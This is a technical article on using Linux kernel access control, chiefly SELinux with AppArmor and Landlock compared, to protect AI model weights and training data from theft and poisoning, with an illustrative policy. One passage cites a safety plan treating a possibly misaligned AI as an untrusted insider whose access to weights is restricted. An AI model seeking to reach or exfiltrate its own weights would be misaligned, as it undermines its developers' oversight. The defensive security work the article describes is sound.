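# Kernel-enforced access control for AI model weights and training data on servers

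## Weights and training data as files, and who can read them

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer computes from training data at great expense. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's consent and retrain it to remove its safeguards. On a server, both the weights and the training data are stored in files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls who can read or change those files, because every program reaches files, memory and devices through it.

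The Linux kernel can apply two kinds of access control. The older kind, discretionary access control (DAC), comes from Unix. It lets a file's owner decide who else may use the file, and it exempts the root account. Under mandatory access control (MAC), an administrator writes a central policy and the kernel enforces it on every process, including those that root runs. SELinux, a Linux kernel module that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2000, was one of the first MAC systems for Linux and is still one of the most popular.

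### From disk to GPU

A model with a trillion weights takes up hundreds of gigabytes on disk, and serving machines often read it from a shared volume. Reading it can take over an hour if the loader and file layout are poorly chosen, according to NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*.

The serving program first requests that the kernel open the weights file. The kernel checks the program's user account against the file's permissions and, if they allow access, returns a file descriptor, a small number the program then uses to refer to the open file. As the program reads the file, the kernel copies the contents from disk into its page cache, an area of main memory that holds recently used file contents. The usual loader for safetensors, a common file format for weights, memory-maps the file, so the cached pages appear directly in the program's memory. According to NVIDIA, the loader puts the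 weights on a GPU by creating an empty array there and copying the data into it.

When a model has to be split over several GPUs, the program normally cuts the arrays into slices in main memory before copying them. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) describes moving this step onto the GPUs. The prototype loader on PyPI's *fastsafetensors* page can also send data from storage to GPU memory without mapping the file. The page cache is still a target for optimization, and in *Accelerating Model Loading in LLM Inference by Programmable Page Cache*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in one deployment scenario their approach gave up to 36% more inference throughput than the other methods they tested.

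A model in service can exist in up to four places at once: on disk, in the page cache, in the program's memory and in the GPU's memory. Unix permissions protect the file on disk, but the kernel checks them only when a program opens the file, as lecture notes from Rutgers University explain. After that, the right to read is attached to the file descriptor and, for a mapped file, also to the page tables, the processor's record of which memory belongs to which process. Lecturers at Stanford University call these migrated permissions. A program that already has the file open can therefore keep reading it after an administrator tightens the permissions.

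Other mechanisms protect the copies in memory and on the GPU. The processor's memory management unit gives each process its own address space, so one program ordinarily cannot read another's memory. The GPU appears in the file system as a device, which a program needs permission to open. The kernel does not check access to the weights file again when a program copies the arrays to the GPU. A thief could therefore target any of these copies, or the raw disk underneath the file system, since a program that can read the disk directly can read every file on it.

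More programs handle training data than handle weights. A collection program writes incoming text or images to a file, a filtering program reads that file and writes a cleaned version, and the training job reads the cleaned version and saves weights at intervals. The kernel checks access each time one of these programs opens a file to read or write.

Two quirks of Unix, both in the Rutgers notes, can spoil this arrangement:

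- Write permission on a directory allows its holder to delete any file there, even a file that he may not write to. He can then put another in its place under the same name. (An optional setting, the sticky bit, limits deletion to owners.)
- A script that creates a file with loose permissions and tightens them a moment later leaves a gap. Anyone who opens the file during the gap keeps access to it.

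### A file that one account can read

Suppose the weights belong to `modelsvc`, an account that exists for the serving program and for no person:

```
$ ls -l /srv/models/model.safetensors
-r-------- 1 modelsvc modelsvc 214748364800 Mar 3 09:12 /srv/models/model.safetensors
```

The leading dash marks a plain file. The next nine characters give the rights of the owner, the owner's group, and everyone else, in sets of three. Only the owner has an `r`, for read. The kernel applies the first set that fits. A program running as `modelsvc` gets the owner's rights, one running as a member of the group gets the group's rights, and any other program gets the rights in the last set. An engineer who tries to copy this file from her own account gets "Permission denied".

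Root can read the file with the same command. In traditional Unix, a process with user ID 0, which is root's, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Linux has since divided root's power into units called capabilities, which are listed in the *capabilities(7)* manual page and which an administrator can remove one at a time. Removing only the capability that overrides file permissions does not keep root from reading the weights, because several others also give access to them.

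| Capability | What it permits | Way to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Skipping file permission checks | Open the file directly |
| CAP_SETUID | Changing a process's user number | Become `modelsvc` and open the file as its owner |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Reading other processes' memory | Copy the weights out of the serving program |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Loading code into the kernel | Run code that no permission check restrains |

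A file's owner, like root, can change its permissions, so any code that runs as `modelsvc` can make the weights readable by every account on the machine. Even without changing the permissions, that code can read the weights and send them anywhere the network allows, because file permissions don't control what happens to data after a permitted read.

### Mandatory rules and the reference monitor

*The Inevitability of Failure*, an NSA paper (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), distinguishes mandatory from discretionary policies by who controls them. A policy is mandatory if a system policy administrator tightly controls both its logic and the security attributes, or labels, that it relies on. It is discretionary if ordinary users can help set either. Even when users are honest, a flawed program running with a user's rights can change discretionary permissions without the user noticing.

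The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *mandatory access control (MAC)* more concretely. Under MAC, someone with legitimate access to information still cannot pass it to unauthorised parties, grant their privileges to others, change labels, choose the labels of new files, or alter the rules. The same definition permits an organisation to exempt "trusted subjects" from some or all of these limits. Every real system has some trusted subjects, and much of the security of a mandatory policy depends on who they are.

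Who can read the files also depends on the mechanism that enforces the policy. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. He required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

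Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, and it failed all of them. Its memory checks were off for most of the time the supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, several penetration tests against it had succeeded, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify. The Linux kernel is many times that size, and its device drivers run with the same full privilege as the code that makes access decisions. SELinux can come fairly close to checking every access, but it cannot make the kernel small, so a flaw in an unrelated driver may let an attacker bypass the policy.

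Most SELinux rules use type enforcement. The administrator assigns a type to each file and a type, called a domain, to each running process, then lists what each domain may do to each type of file. The kernel denies anything not listed. A policy can therefore let the serving program read the weights while blocking a root shell in a different domain from reading them.

Role-based access control builds on this by attaching rights to a job, such as "trainer" or "auditor", and people get those rights when they take on the job. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests it as a way to restrict access to weights and source code. SELinux uses roles more narrowly, to limit which domains a user can enter.

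### Theft and tampering

Access rules protect confidentiality by limiting who can read a file, and integrity by limiting who can write to it. Without limits on reading, a thief could copy the weights, or private records could leak from a training set. Someone with improper write access could alter the weights to change the model's behavior, or poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model something its developer did not intend. The serving program needs to read the weights but never to write to them, so even a simple policy can prevent it from altering them by denying it write access.

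Confidentiality is harder, since the serving program has to read the weights and also answer requests over the network. The strictest mandatory policies forbid a process that has read secret data from writing to a public channel, so a model server can only work under them as an exception.

Even when a policy closes the ordinary channels, two programs can still signal through covert ones, which use something that nobody meant for communication. One of the Stanford examples uses the current position in a shared open file, which carries 4 bytes at a time. Sending the 200-gigabyte file above this way would take more than 50 billion transfers, while a password or one person's medical record would take only a handful. Covert channels are therefore a much more serious worry for training data than for whole sets of weights.

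The classic Biba model protects integrity by reversing the secrecy rules. A process that reads untrustworthy data drops to a lower level and may no longer write to trusted files. Applied strictly, this would stop most AI training, because a job that reads text from the open web could never write trusted weights. Some trusted program therefore has to approve the data before training. Loscocco and colleagues describe how type enforcement can build an "assured pipeline", in which data from a given source can reach a given destination only through a particular program. For a training set, this would mean that the collection program can write only raw files, only the filter can turn raw files into approved ones, and the training job can open only approved files. The kernel can guarantee that the data went through the filter, but it cannot check whether the filter caught the poisoned data.

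### Four adversaries

RAND, a US research organisation, grades weight security by the attacker's resources. For kernel rules, it is more useful to sort attackers by the access they start with.

A compromised service is a legitimate program that an attacker has taken over, for instance through a flaw in how it handles requests. The attacker can then do whatever the program could already do. Stanford lecturers give the example of Symantec AntiVirus 10, which had a remotely exploitable flaw and needed access to all of a user's files to do its job. A model server similarly needs to read its weights, so an attacker who takes it over can read them too.

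Anderson built his report around the insider who has an ordinary account and perhaps a good reason to use the machine. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the computer and its users, which does not help against a malicious user who already has legitimate access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* raises the case of researchers or testers who receive the weights with permission and then share them without it, which rules on the server can do little to prevent.

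An attacker running code under a limited account can exploit a bug to gain root, a step called local privilege escalation. Unix permissions then no longer protect the files. A mandatory policy may still protect them, depending on the bug. Some bugs give the attacker a root process that is still subject to the policy, while others give control of the kernel that enforces it.

System administrators use their authorized root access to install software, load drivers and restart machines. On many servers they can also edit the mandatory access control policy or switch it off, so they can bypass it without exploiting a flaw. The policy constrains them only to the extent that other safeguards prevent them from changing or disabling it.

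### Why least privilege comes first

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many teams collect data, train a large model and refine it afterwards, so many people end up with access to the weights. Its "first line of defense" is therefore least privilege, which gives access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This covers buildings and clusters as well as software. A dedicated team monitors who uses which access, looking for anomalies and for rights it can withdraw.

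It makes sense to start by limiting who can read the weights because this helps to some degree against all four adversaries. Stealing an account that cannot read the weights does not give an attacker the weights, and a flaw in a program that cannot read them does not directly expose them. Shah and colleagues also want to limit how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. Engineers then need interfaces that let them do their ordinary work without holding the files, and the developer can harden those interfaces. Shah and colleagues would also restrict the access of an AI system that may be misaligned, treating it as an untrusted insider. Their passage on weights is a plan and gives no figures for how many people have access or how often the controls fail, but the reasoning does not depend on such figures.

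Even under least privilege, somebody must keep access. Shah and colleagues therefore also propose hardening the surrounding systems and putting a narrow interface between the model and the applications that use it. An attacker who can only query the model may still recover approximate weights or details of its architecture over time, without opening a file. Because attackers and insiders can get past some of these defences, Shah and colleagues also propose hardware that keeps the model encrypted in memory while it runs. They expect this to be easier for serving a model than for training one, where it requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes debugging harder.

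## SELinux: how the kernel decides each access

Type enforcement dates from the mid-1980s, when engineers at Honeywell were designing the Secure Ada Target, a computer for classified work. The machine had to print each document's classification at the top and bottom of every page, and the engineers wanted to prove that nothing could reach the printer without these markings. Only one program, the labeller, should be able to produce marked data, and the printer driver should accept only that data.

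Integrity levels like Biba's could not express this. If marked and unmarked data shared a level, the rules could not distinguish them, and a hostile program could alter the markings on the way to the printer. If marked data had the higher level, information would move up in integrity at every step, which such rules forbid, so each program in the chain would need an exemption. The engineers used a table instead:

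| Domain | Unmarked data | Marked data |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read and write | No access |
| Labeller | Read | Read and write |
| Printer driver | No access | Read |

No program in this design needed an exemption. A second table listed which domains could call programs in which other domains. User programs could call the labeller, but only the labeller could call the printer driver. Anyone can confirm from the two tables that data cannot bypass the labeller.

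### From Flask to the Linux kernel

The Honeywell group became Secure Computing Corporation, which worked with the NSA on a prototype operating system called DTOS. DTOS handled policy changes poorly while the machine was running. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) presented a successor that the company and the NSA developed with the University of Utah.

Flask divides the work between object managers and a security server. An object manager, such as the part of the system that handles files, controls access to its objects but contains no policy. The security server holds the policy and computes the decisions. An administrator can therefore change the policy or replace the security server without changing the code that enforces its decisions.

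Flask's designers also wanted to revoke permissions that had already migrated into open files and page tables. When the policy changes, the security server notifies every object manager that may hold an outdated decision. Each manager updates its records, withdraws any migrated permissions, and reports that it has finished. In the prototype, only the microkernel, the small core of the system, did all of this. The file server could withdraw permissions from open files but could not interrupt an operation already under way.

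In December 2000, the NSA released SELinux, which brings Flask's design to Linux, as a set of changes to the kernel's source code. Kroah-Hartman reports in *Using the Kernel Security Module Interface* that when SELinux's developers presented it at the 2001 Linux Kernel Summit, attendees agreed that Linux needed a general framework so that different security models could work without changes to the main kernel code. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, preferred this to choosing among the competing projects.

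The result was Linux Security Modules (LSM), which became part of the mainstream kernel in December 2003. It consists mainly of hooks, points in the kernel's code where a security module can refuse an operation before it happens. In SELinux today, the hooks turn the kernel's own file, process and network code into object managers. SELinux has only one security server, which is also inside the kernel, as GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux* (2023) explains.

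### One request from start to finish

SELinux attaches a label, or security context, to every process and object. A web server might have the label `system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0`, which gives its user, role, type and level in that order. Suppose this server tries to read a directory called `webpages` whose type is `nfs_t`, the usual type for files on a network file system that supplies no labels. The kernel handles the request as follows.

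1. The server calls `open` with a path. The kernel follows the path to an inode, its record of the file or directory itself, which stays the same whatever names the file has.
2. The kernel checks the ordinary Unix permissions. If they forbid the access, the request fails here.
3. The kernel calls an LSM hook, `security_inode_permission()`, which passes the inode and the requested kind of access to SELinux.
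4. SELinux looks up the labels of the process and the inode. The kernel represents each label by a number, a security identifier, because comparing numbers is faster than comparing text.
5. SELinux searches the access vector cache, a table of earlier decisions. The blog ImperialViolet (2009) describes it as a map from a subject, an object and a class, such as "file" or "directory", to the set of permitted operations.
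6. If the cache has no entry, the security server computes one from the policy. It returns the decisions for all the operations in that class at once, so a later request to write to the same directory needs no new computation.
7. If the set includes the requested operation, the kernel opens the directory. Otherwise the server gets an error, and the kernel normally logs the refusal.

Because step 2 comes before step 3, SELinux can restrict access but not grant it. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) explains that the kernel rejects many requests before it reaches a hook, and that letting modules overrule those rejections would have required many more hooks. An SELinux rule that lets a program read the weights therefore has no effect if the file's Unix permissions forbid the read.

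Root normally passes step 2 because it has the capability to skip file permission checks. SELinux can deny a domain the use of that capability, and even where it doesn't, root still has to pass step 3. Packt's *SELinux System Administration* shows a root shell (user number 0) in the domain `sysadm_t`. The kernel doesn't let the shell read `/etc/shadow`, the file of hashed passwords, or change the file's permissions.

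The LSM hook runs after the kernel has found the object it's going to use. If the kernel checked only the path when the program made its request, an attacker could make that path point to another file after the check.

Wright and colleagues also put hooks on reads and writes to files that are already open, so that a module can check access again after a policy change. SELinux uses these hooks, so an administrator who tightens the policy can cut off a program partway through a file. However, a program that has mapped a file into memory reads it without calling the kernel, so the hooks don't run. The usual safetensors loader maps its files, so a model server can keep reading weights it has already mapped until someone stops the server.

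The effect of these checks on a current server's speed is unclear. Wright and colleagues tested a web server on a machine with two 550 MHz processors. SELinux reduced the number of connections per second by about 16% with a kernel built for one processor and 21% with one built for two. Part of that reduction came from the LSM framework, which lowered the rate by 5 to 7% even without SELinux, mostly because of its hooks on network traffic. These figures are far too old to use for planning, and developers are still reducing the overhead. In April 2025 Paul Moore, who maintains SELinux, added a change that reduces the work needed to follow paths. The slowdown should be tiny for weights, since a server opens a few very large files and then spends its time copying. Measuring it is more worthwhile for a training job that opens millions of small files.

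### What a refusal leaves in the log

The attempt on `webpages` comes from Red Hat's *SELinux denials in the Audit log*, which prints the resulting record. Its fields are:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type=AVC` | The record concerns an SELinux access decision (AVC stands for access vector cache) |
| `msg=audit(1395177286.929:1638)` | The time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18 March 2014, and the event's serial number |
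| `denied { read }` | The operation that the policy does not permit |
| `pid=6591` | The number of the process |
| `comm="httpd"` | The name of the process, which a program can change |
| `name="webpages"` | The last part of the path |
| `dev="0:37"`, `ino=2112` | The file system and the inode number, which together identify the directory |
| `scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0` | The label of the source, here the web server |
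| `tcontext=system_u:object_r:nfs_t:s0` | The label of the target |
| `tclass=dir` | The class of the target, a directory |

An investigator can trust the labels and the inode number more than the two names. A thief can name his program `httpd`, but that does not put it in the domain `httpd_t`.

An access marked "denied" may still have succeeded. Red Hat's *Raw Audit Messages* explains that a companion record for the same event contains `success=no` if the call failed and `success=yes` if it went through, for instance because the domain was in permissive mode. Newer Linux kernels also add `permissive=0` or `permissive=1` to the "denied" record itself.

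An investigator looking for evidence of theft will find large gaps in the log. SELinux does not record attempts that the Unix permissions stop at step 2. Policy writers can also turn off logging for refusals they consider harmless. Most importantly, SELinux does not normally log accesses that it allows, so a hijacked model server that reads its own weights and sends them away leaves no denial for the read. An administrator who wants a record of successful reads must add a separate rule.

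### The policy as a set

The core of an SELinux policy is a set of permitted combinations. Let $T$ be the set of types, $C$ the object classes and $P$ the permissions. The policy is then a set

$$A \subseteq T \times T \times C \times P$$

and a process in domain $d$ may perform operation $p$ on an object of type $t$ and class $c$ only if $(d, t, c, p)$ is in $A$. Domains need no set of their own, because in SELinux a domain is simply a type that a process has. For example, this rule adds two combinations to $A$:

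```
allow fsadm_t fixed_disk_device_t:blk_file { read write };
```

The policy lets programs in the domain `fsadm_t`, such as the tool that repairs file systems, read and write the raw disk. The kernel denies any access absent from $A$, the set of combinations that `allow` rules permit, so adding an `allow` rule can only widen access. A policy can also contain assertions, which list combinations that must never appear in $A$. If a rule added later violates an assertion, the policy fails to compile.

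Two further relations govern people. $UR$ pairs SELinux users with the roles they may take, and $RD$ pairs roles with the domains they may enter. A process can have user $u$, role $r$ and domain $d$ only if $(u, r)$ is in $UR$ and $(r, d)$ is in $RD$. The role gives no access to any file. Loscocco and Smalley, in *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux*, concede that these roles add no security beyond a strict type enforcement policy. They are useful because an administrator can manage a few roles more easily than a long list of domains for every person.

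The early version of SELinux that Loscocco and Smalley describe had about 140 permissions in 28 classes, so a policy could make finer distinctions than Unix's read, write and execute bits allow. Their example policy lets a file-transfer server append to a log but not rewrite earlier entries.

It also covers the other ways to data that root has on an ordinary system:

- Only a small set of domains can open the raw disk, and a program needs a specific rule to enter one of them.
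- Only `klogd_t`, the domain of the program that collects kernel messages, can read the devices that expose the kernel's memory.
- Only `insmod_t` can use the capability to load code into the kernel.
- Most domains can trace, and so read the memory of, only processes in the same domain.

These rules block much of what a hijacked service could otherwise do after becoming root. They restrict an administrator much less, because the same example policy lets `sysadm_t` start the programs that run in `fsadm_t` and `insmod_t`, and through them access the raw disk and load kernel modules. To restrain administrators, a policy has to separate those powers.

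Loscocco and Smalley see an advantage in type enforcement needing no "trusted subjects" outside the rules. The mechanism does not need them, but some domains still have enough access to do serious damage. Because the rules cover these domains too, an auditor can find them by reading the policy. With 1,000 types there are a million ordered pairs, so in practice the auditor needs software. Loscocco and Smalley acknowledged that the table could become complex and expected people to adapt a shared base policy.

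A search for rules that mention the weights' type also misses indirect access. If a domain can read files of type $a$ and write files of type $b$, a program running in it can copy data from the first to the second, where any domain that can read $b$ can read it. Each such pair can be drawn as an arrow from $a$ to $b$. The weights can end up in files of any type that a chain of arrows reaches from the weights' type. A policy keeps the weights confidential only if there are no such chains or if no program along them passes the weights on.

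### Entering a domain

A process normally changes domain only when it starts a new program, in what SELinux calls a domain transition. Consider a startup script in the domain `initrc_t` that runs the disk repair tool. The tool's program file has the type `fsadm_exec_t`, and the policy must contain three permissions:

- `initrc_t` may execute files of type `fsadm_exec_t`.
- `fsadm_t` may use files of type `fsadm_exec_t` as an entry point.
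- `initrc_t` may make the transition to `fsadm_t`.

A fourth rule, `type_transition`, makes the change automatic. It grants no access, and without the other three the transition fails.

The entry point ties a domain's rights to particular code. An attacker in `initrc_t` who gives his own program the repair tool's name can't use it to enter `fsadm_t` unless its file also has the type `fsadm_exec_t`. The policy therefore has to protect the program files and the right to relabel them as carefully as the data. Entry points don't protect against flaws in the approved program. Someone who hijacks the repair tool while it runs gets all of `fsadm_t`'s rights, including access to the raw disk.

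SELinux records who started a process as the "SELinux user", which is separate from the Unix account. In the example policy, only the login program and the scheduler may change the SELinux user. A process that changes its Unix account to root therefore keeps the same SELinux user and the same choice of roles.

Loscocco and Smalley's configuration permits a role change only at login or through a program called `newrole`, which asks for authentication, so a malicious program cannot quietly turn a user's session into an administrator's. Their policy also stops remote logins from going straight into the administrator's domain, because some remote login methods of the time did not always require a password. A remote user who needs that domain has to run `newrole` after logging in.

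### Constraints, levels and categories

In addition to the `allow` rules, the kernel checks constraints, which are conditions on how two labels relate. Even a broad `allow` rule cannot override them. A constraint could require, for instance, that a process keep its SELinux user in every domain transition unless it runs in the login program's domain. If $K_{c,p}$ stands for all the constraints on permission $p$ in class $c$, the kernel grants a request only when the Unix permissions allow it, $(d, t, c, p)$ is in $A$, and the two labels satisfy $K_{c,p}$.

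Constraints also give the fourth part of the label its force. A level consists of a sensitivity, such as `s0`, and a set of categories, such as `c5,c12`. One level dominates another if its sensitivity is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

$$(s_1, C_1) \geq (s_2, C_2) \iff s_1 \geq s_2 \text{ and } C_2 \subseteq C_1$$

Under a strict multi-level policy, a process may read a file only if the process's level dominates the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's level dominates its own, which prevents it from copying secrets to a lower level. The shell in Packt's example has the range `s0-s0:c0.c1023`, which runs from the lowest sensitivity with no categories to the same sensitivity with all 1,024 categories.

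Most general-purpose systems use a single sensitivity, so only categories separate processes and files. Categories are useful when two processes, such as two copies of one service, run in the same domain but should not share files, because the same type rules apply to both. If the administrator gives one copy the category `c1` and the other `c2`, and labels their files to match, constraints can stop each copy from opening the other's files. The policy needs no new types, which makes categories practical for workloads that are frequently created and removed.

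### Permissive mode and unconfined logins

In enforcing mode, SELinux refuses whatever the policy does not permit. In permissive mode, it makes the same decisions and logs the refusals but lets the operations proceed. The Japanese developer site Qiita describes permissive mode as a way of checking a configuration. An administrator can also apply it to a single domain while the rest of the policy stays in force. A policy meant to protect model weights does not block access in permissive mode, and it is easy to forget that the mode is on because everything works and the log still records accesses as "denied".

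A more common weakness is that ordinary logins, including root's, are unconfined by default. The original design gave every person a confined domain. According to NSA's *SELinux Security Policy Abstractions*, each user role had an initial domain for the login shell, from which programs could move to other domains. Fedora, the community Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, tried a strict policy of this kind in 2004, but too many ordinary programs stopped working. It then adopted a "targeted" policy, which confines services such as web servers and puts ordinary logins in the domain `unconfined_t`.

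This was a reasonable compromise. A policy writer can list the limited number of things a mail server does, but cannot predict every permission a person at a shell will need to install a new tool, compile a program or debug a service. An administrator who meets repeated unexplained refusals may well switch SELinux off altogether, which would remove the protection from the services too.

The kernel checks unconfined processes too, but it finds an `allow` rule for nearly everything they request. The targeted policy therefore works best against a compromised service, which usually stays in its confined domain even if the attacker becomes root. An attacker who logs in with an administrator's stolen password gets `unconfined_t`, and SELinux normally lets them read the weights. So knowing that SELinux is on isn't enough to tell whether insiders can read the weights. `id -Z` prints the current shell's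 label, which shows which domain's rules apply.

### Copying, renaming and linking a weights file

SELinux stores a file's label with the file. The rules in SubDomain, an older project, instead referred to programs and file paths. Its successor, AppArmor, is the default on Ubuntu. An AppArmor profile belongs to a program and lists the paths that the program may use. Administrators generally find profiles easier to read than SELinux policies because a path like `/srv/models/model.safetensors` needs no explanation, unlike a type name.

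Landlock, another Linux security module, lets a process give up some of its own access without needing root or an administrator. Any programs the process starts inherit the limits and cannot remove them. Landlock controls which directories a program may read and write, and newer versions also limit network ports and signals to other processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Landlock as part of a tool that confines the code AI agents run on developers' machines. The tool needs Linux 6.12 or later for all of these features.

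A Landlock rule applies to a directory and everything below it, or to a single file. The kernel ties the rule to that directory or file rather than to the text of its path, but access to a file inside a directory still depends on where the file is. The three systems therefore behave differently when someone moves or duplicates the weights:

| Change | SELinux | AppArmor | Landlock, with a rule on a directory |
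|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to another directory | The copy normally gets a type that depends on the new directory and the domain of the copying program | Rules for the new path apply to the copy | Rules for the new directory apply to the copy |
| Rename into another directory on the same file system | The file keeps its type | Rules for the new path apply | Rules for the new directory apply |
| Hard link (a second name for the same file) | Both names lead to the same type | Each path has its own rules | Access depends on the directory in the path used |
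| Symbolic link (a file that points to another path) | The type of the target decides | The path of the target decides | The location of the target decides |

SELinux handles renames and hard links best, because a hijacked program cannot avoid a file's label by using another name for the file. With path rules, a second name in a less protected directory could give the program access, so both AppArmor and Landlock restrict how a confined program may create links. Landlock stops a process from moving or linking a file into another directory if the process would gain access to the file that way.

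Path-based rules have an advantage when software replaces a file. A training job may write new weights to a temporary file and then rename it over the old one. AppArmor's rules for the final path cover the new weights at once, but under SELinux the new file keeps the type it got when the job created it. If the job created it in a general temporary directory, many other domains may be able to read that type.

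Administrators can correct such mistakes with `setfiles`, a program that assigns labels from a list of path patterns. Careless use can also remove protection. If someone moves the weights file to a directory listed as ordinary data, the file keeps its protective type only until the next relabelling.

None of the three protects a copy automatically. The copy is a separate object, and its protection depends on where the copying program puts it. Only a program that can read the weights can copy them, so the policy has to limit which programs can read the weights and where those programs can write.

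The systems also differ in which processes they restrict. In SELinux, the type on the weights file applies to every process on the machine, and the kernel denies access to any process whose domain has no matching rule. An AppArmor profile restricts only the program it covers. An administrator's shell normally has no profile, so it can open the file if Unix permissions allow it. Landlock affects only the group of processes that restricted itself. A model server could use it to give up access to everything except its weights, which would limit the damage if someone hijacked the server, but a root shell elsewhere on the machine could still read the file. Wang and Zheng therefore exclude privileged local attackers and kernel flaws from the threats their tool addresses.

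## A policy for one server that trains and serves a model

SELinux does little for a model server until someone writes a policy for that server. Red Hat's *Using SELinux*, the manual for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9, describes two ways to run a custom application in enforcing mode. Administrators can write a policy for the application or run it in `unconfined_service_t`, which is as permissive for services as `unconfined_t` is for logins.

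The policy in this section is an illustration that nobody has deployed. It covers a single machine that collects data, trains a model and answers requests over the internet. It leaves out the routine permissions that real programs need, such as reading shared libraries, searching directories and using the GPU.

### Four types of file and five programs

The server's data files have four types:

- `traindata_t` for training data
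- `checkpoint_t` for checkpoints, the copies of the weights that the training job saves at intervals
- `weights_t` for released weights
- `output_t` for answers on their way to users

Each of the five programs runs in its own domain. The intake program downloads text and stores it. The trainer turns that text into checkpoints, and the publisher copies an approved checkpoint into the release directory. The inference program loads the released weights and computes answers, which the gateway sends to users.

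| Domain | Training data | Checkpoints | Released weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intake_t` | Append | None | None | None |
| `trainer_t` | Read | Read and write | None | None |
| `publisher_t` | None | Read | Write | None |
| `inference_t` | None | None | Read | Append |
| `gateway_t` | None | None | None | Read |

Five domains and four types make 20 pairs, and only 8 of them need any access. Each of the 8 gets one rule:

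```
allow intake_t    traindata_t:file  { create open append getattr };
allow trainer_t   traindata_t:file  { open read map getattr };
allow trainer_t   checkpoint_t:file { create open read write map getattr rename unlink };
allow publisher_t checkpoint_t:file { open read getattr };
allow publisher_t weights_t:file    { create open write getattr };
allow inference_t weights_t:file    { open read map getattr };
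allow inference_t output_t:file     { create open append getattr };
allow gateway_t   output_t:file     { open read getattr };
```

The other 12 pairs need no rule. The `getattr` permission lets a program read a file's size and dates, and `map` lets it memory-map the file, which the usual safetensors loader needs to do. The intake program can append to the training data but cannot read it back or rewrite earlier records. An attacker who takes over that program can therefore add poisoned text but cannot copy the existing data.

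The gateway also has to pass users' requests to the inference program. It can do this through a local datagram socket, a message channel between programs on one machine:

```
allow gateway_t inference_t:unix_dgram_socket sendto;
```

Without a matching rule for the other direction, the inference program cannot reply this way and has to put its answers in output files.

Shah and colleagues expect attackers to target the trained weights first, but recommend protecting every stage, including the data and any auxiliary classifiers. On this server, the last checkpoint usually holds the same weights as the release, so the checkpoint needs equally strict rules.

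### Two assertions

Someone will edit the policy later, perhaps in a hurry. Two `neverallow` assertions guard against the worst mistakes:

```
neverallow { domain -inference_t } weights_t:file { read map };
neverallow { trainer_t publisher_t inference_t }
           self:{ tcp_socket udp_socket rawip_socket } create;
```

The assertion about `weights_t` forbids any rule that lets a domain other than `inference_t` read the released weights. `domain` is a conventional name for the group of all process types. The assertion about sockets keeps the three programs that handle weights from opening ordinary network connections. A full version would also list the rarer kinds of network socket. A training job that runs on several machines would violate the socket assertion because the machines have to exchange data.

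On a stock system, the assertion about `weights_t` may well fail at first. Policies usually put every file type in one large group and give the unconfined domain access to the whole group, so adding `weights_t` to that group makes the compiler report a conflict. The policy author then has to keep the type out of the group or do without unconfined domains, and either choice makes the policy much stronger.

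The policy compiler checks `neverallow` assertions, but the kernel does not enforce them, so they do nothing if an administrator has turned the check off. On Red Hat's systems, the `expand-check` setting in `semanage.conf` controls whether the tools run this check when someone installs a new policy module.

### A role for each job

Researchers, release staff and operators each get a role with its own login domain. None of these domains can open the four types of data file. People work through the services instead:

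```
role researcher_r types researcher_t;
role release_r    types release_t;
role operator_r   types operator_t;

allow researcher_t trainer_unit_t:service   { start stop status };
allow release_t    publisher_unit_t:service { start status };
allow operator_t   { intake_unit_t inference_unit_t gateway_unit_t }:service
                   { start stop status };
```

These rules depend on systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most Linux systems. According to Red Hat, systemd looks up the labels of the requester and of the unit file, which describes the service, then checks with SELinux whether the policy allows the action. If it does, systemd starts the service in the service's own domain, and the requester stays in theirs. Red Hat advises administrators to start services only this way, because a program started by hand from a shell can end up with the wrong label.

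Researchers can train models and release staff can publish checkpoints, but neither group can do both. Operators can restart the inference program but can't read what it loads. These limits still apply to someone who becomes root, as long as they stay in the same login domain. Someone must also be able to change the policy, and that person can override all of these limits.

Researchers write the training code, so they can indirectly use the access that `trainer_t` has. Tying the domain to an approved program file helps less than usual, because the approved program is the Python interpreter, which will run any script that `trainer_t` can read. The scripts therefore need their own type, which `researcher_t` cannot write to, and new code should get that type only after a colleague has reviewed it.

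### Can the weights reach the network?

To trace where data can go, draw an arrow from a file type to each domain that can read it, and from a domain to each type that it can write. Square brackets mark the file types:

```
network <-> intake -> [training data] -> trainer <-> [checkpoints]

|

v
network <-> gateway <- [output] <- inference <- [weights] <- publisher
               |                       ^
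               +------- requests ------+
```

The arrows lead from the released weights to the network by a single route, through the inference program, the output files and the gateway. Checkpoints and training data also reach this route because they flow into the released weights. Removing the inference program, the output type or the gateway would cut the route, but would also stop the service from answering requests.

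Neither assertion detects this route, because the gateway never reads the weights and the inference program never opens a network connection. In *IFCIL*, Ceragioli, Galletta and colleagues (2022) describe the same gap in a policy for wireless routers. A `neverallow` rule there keeps untrusted programs from accessing a sensitive device, but a trusted program can copy the device's data into a file that untrusted programs are allowed to read.

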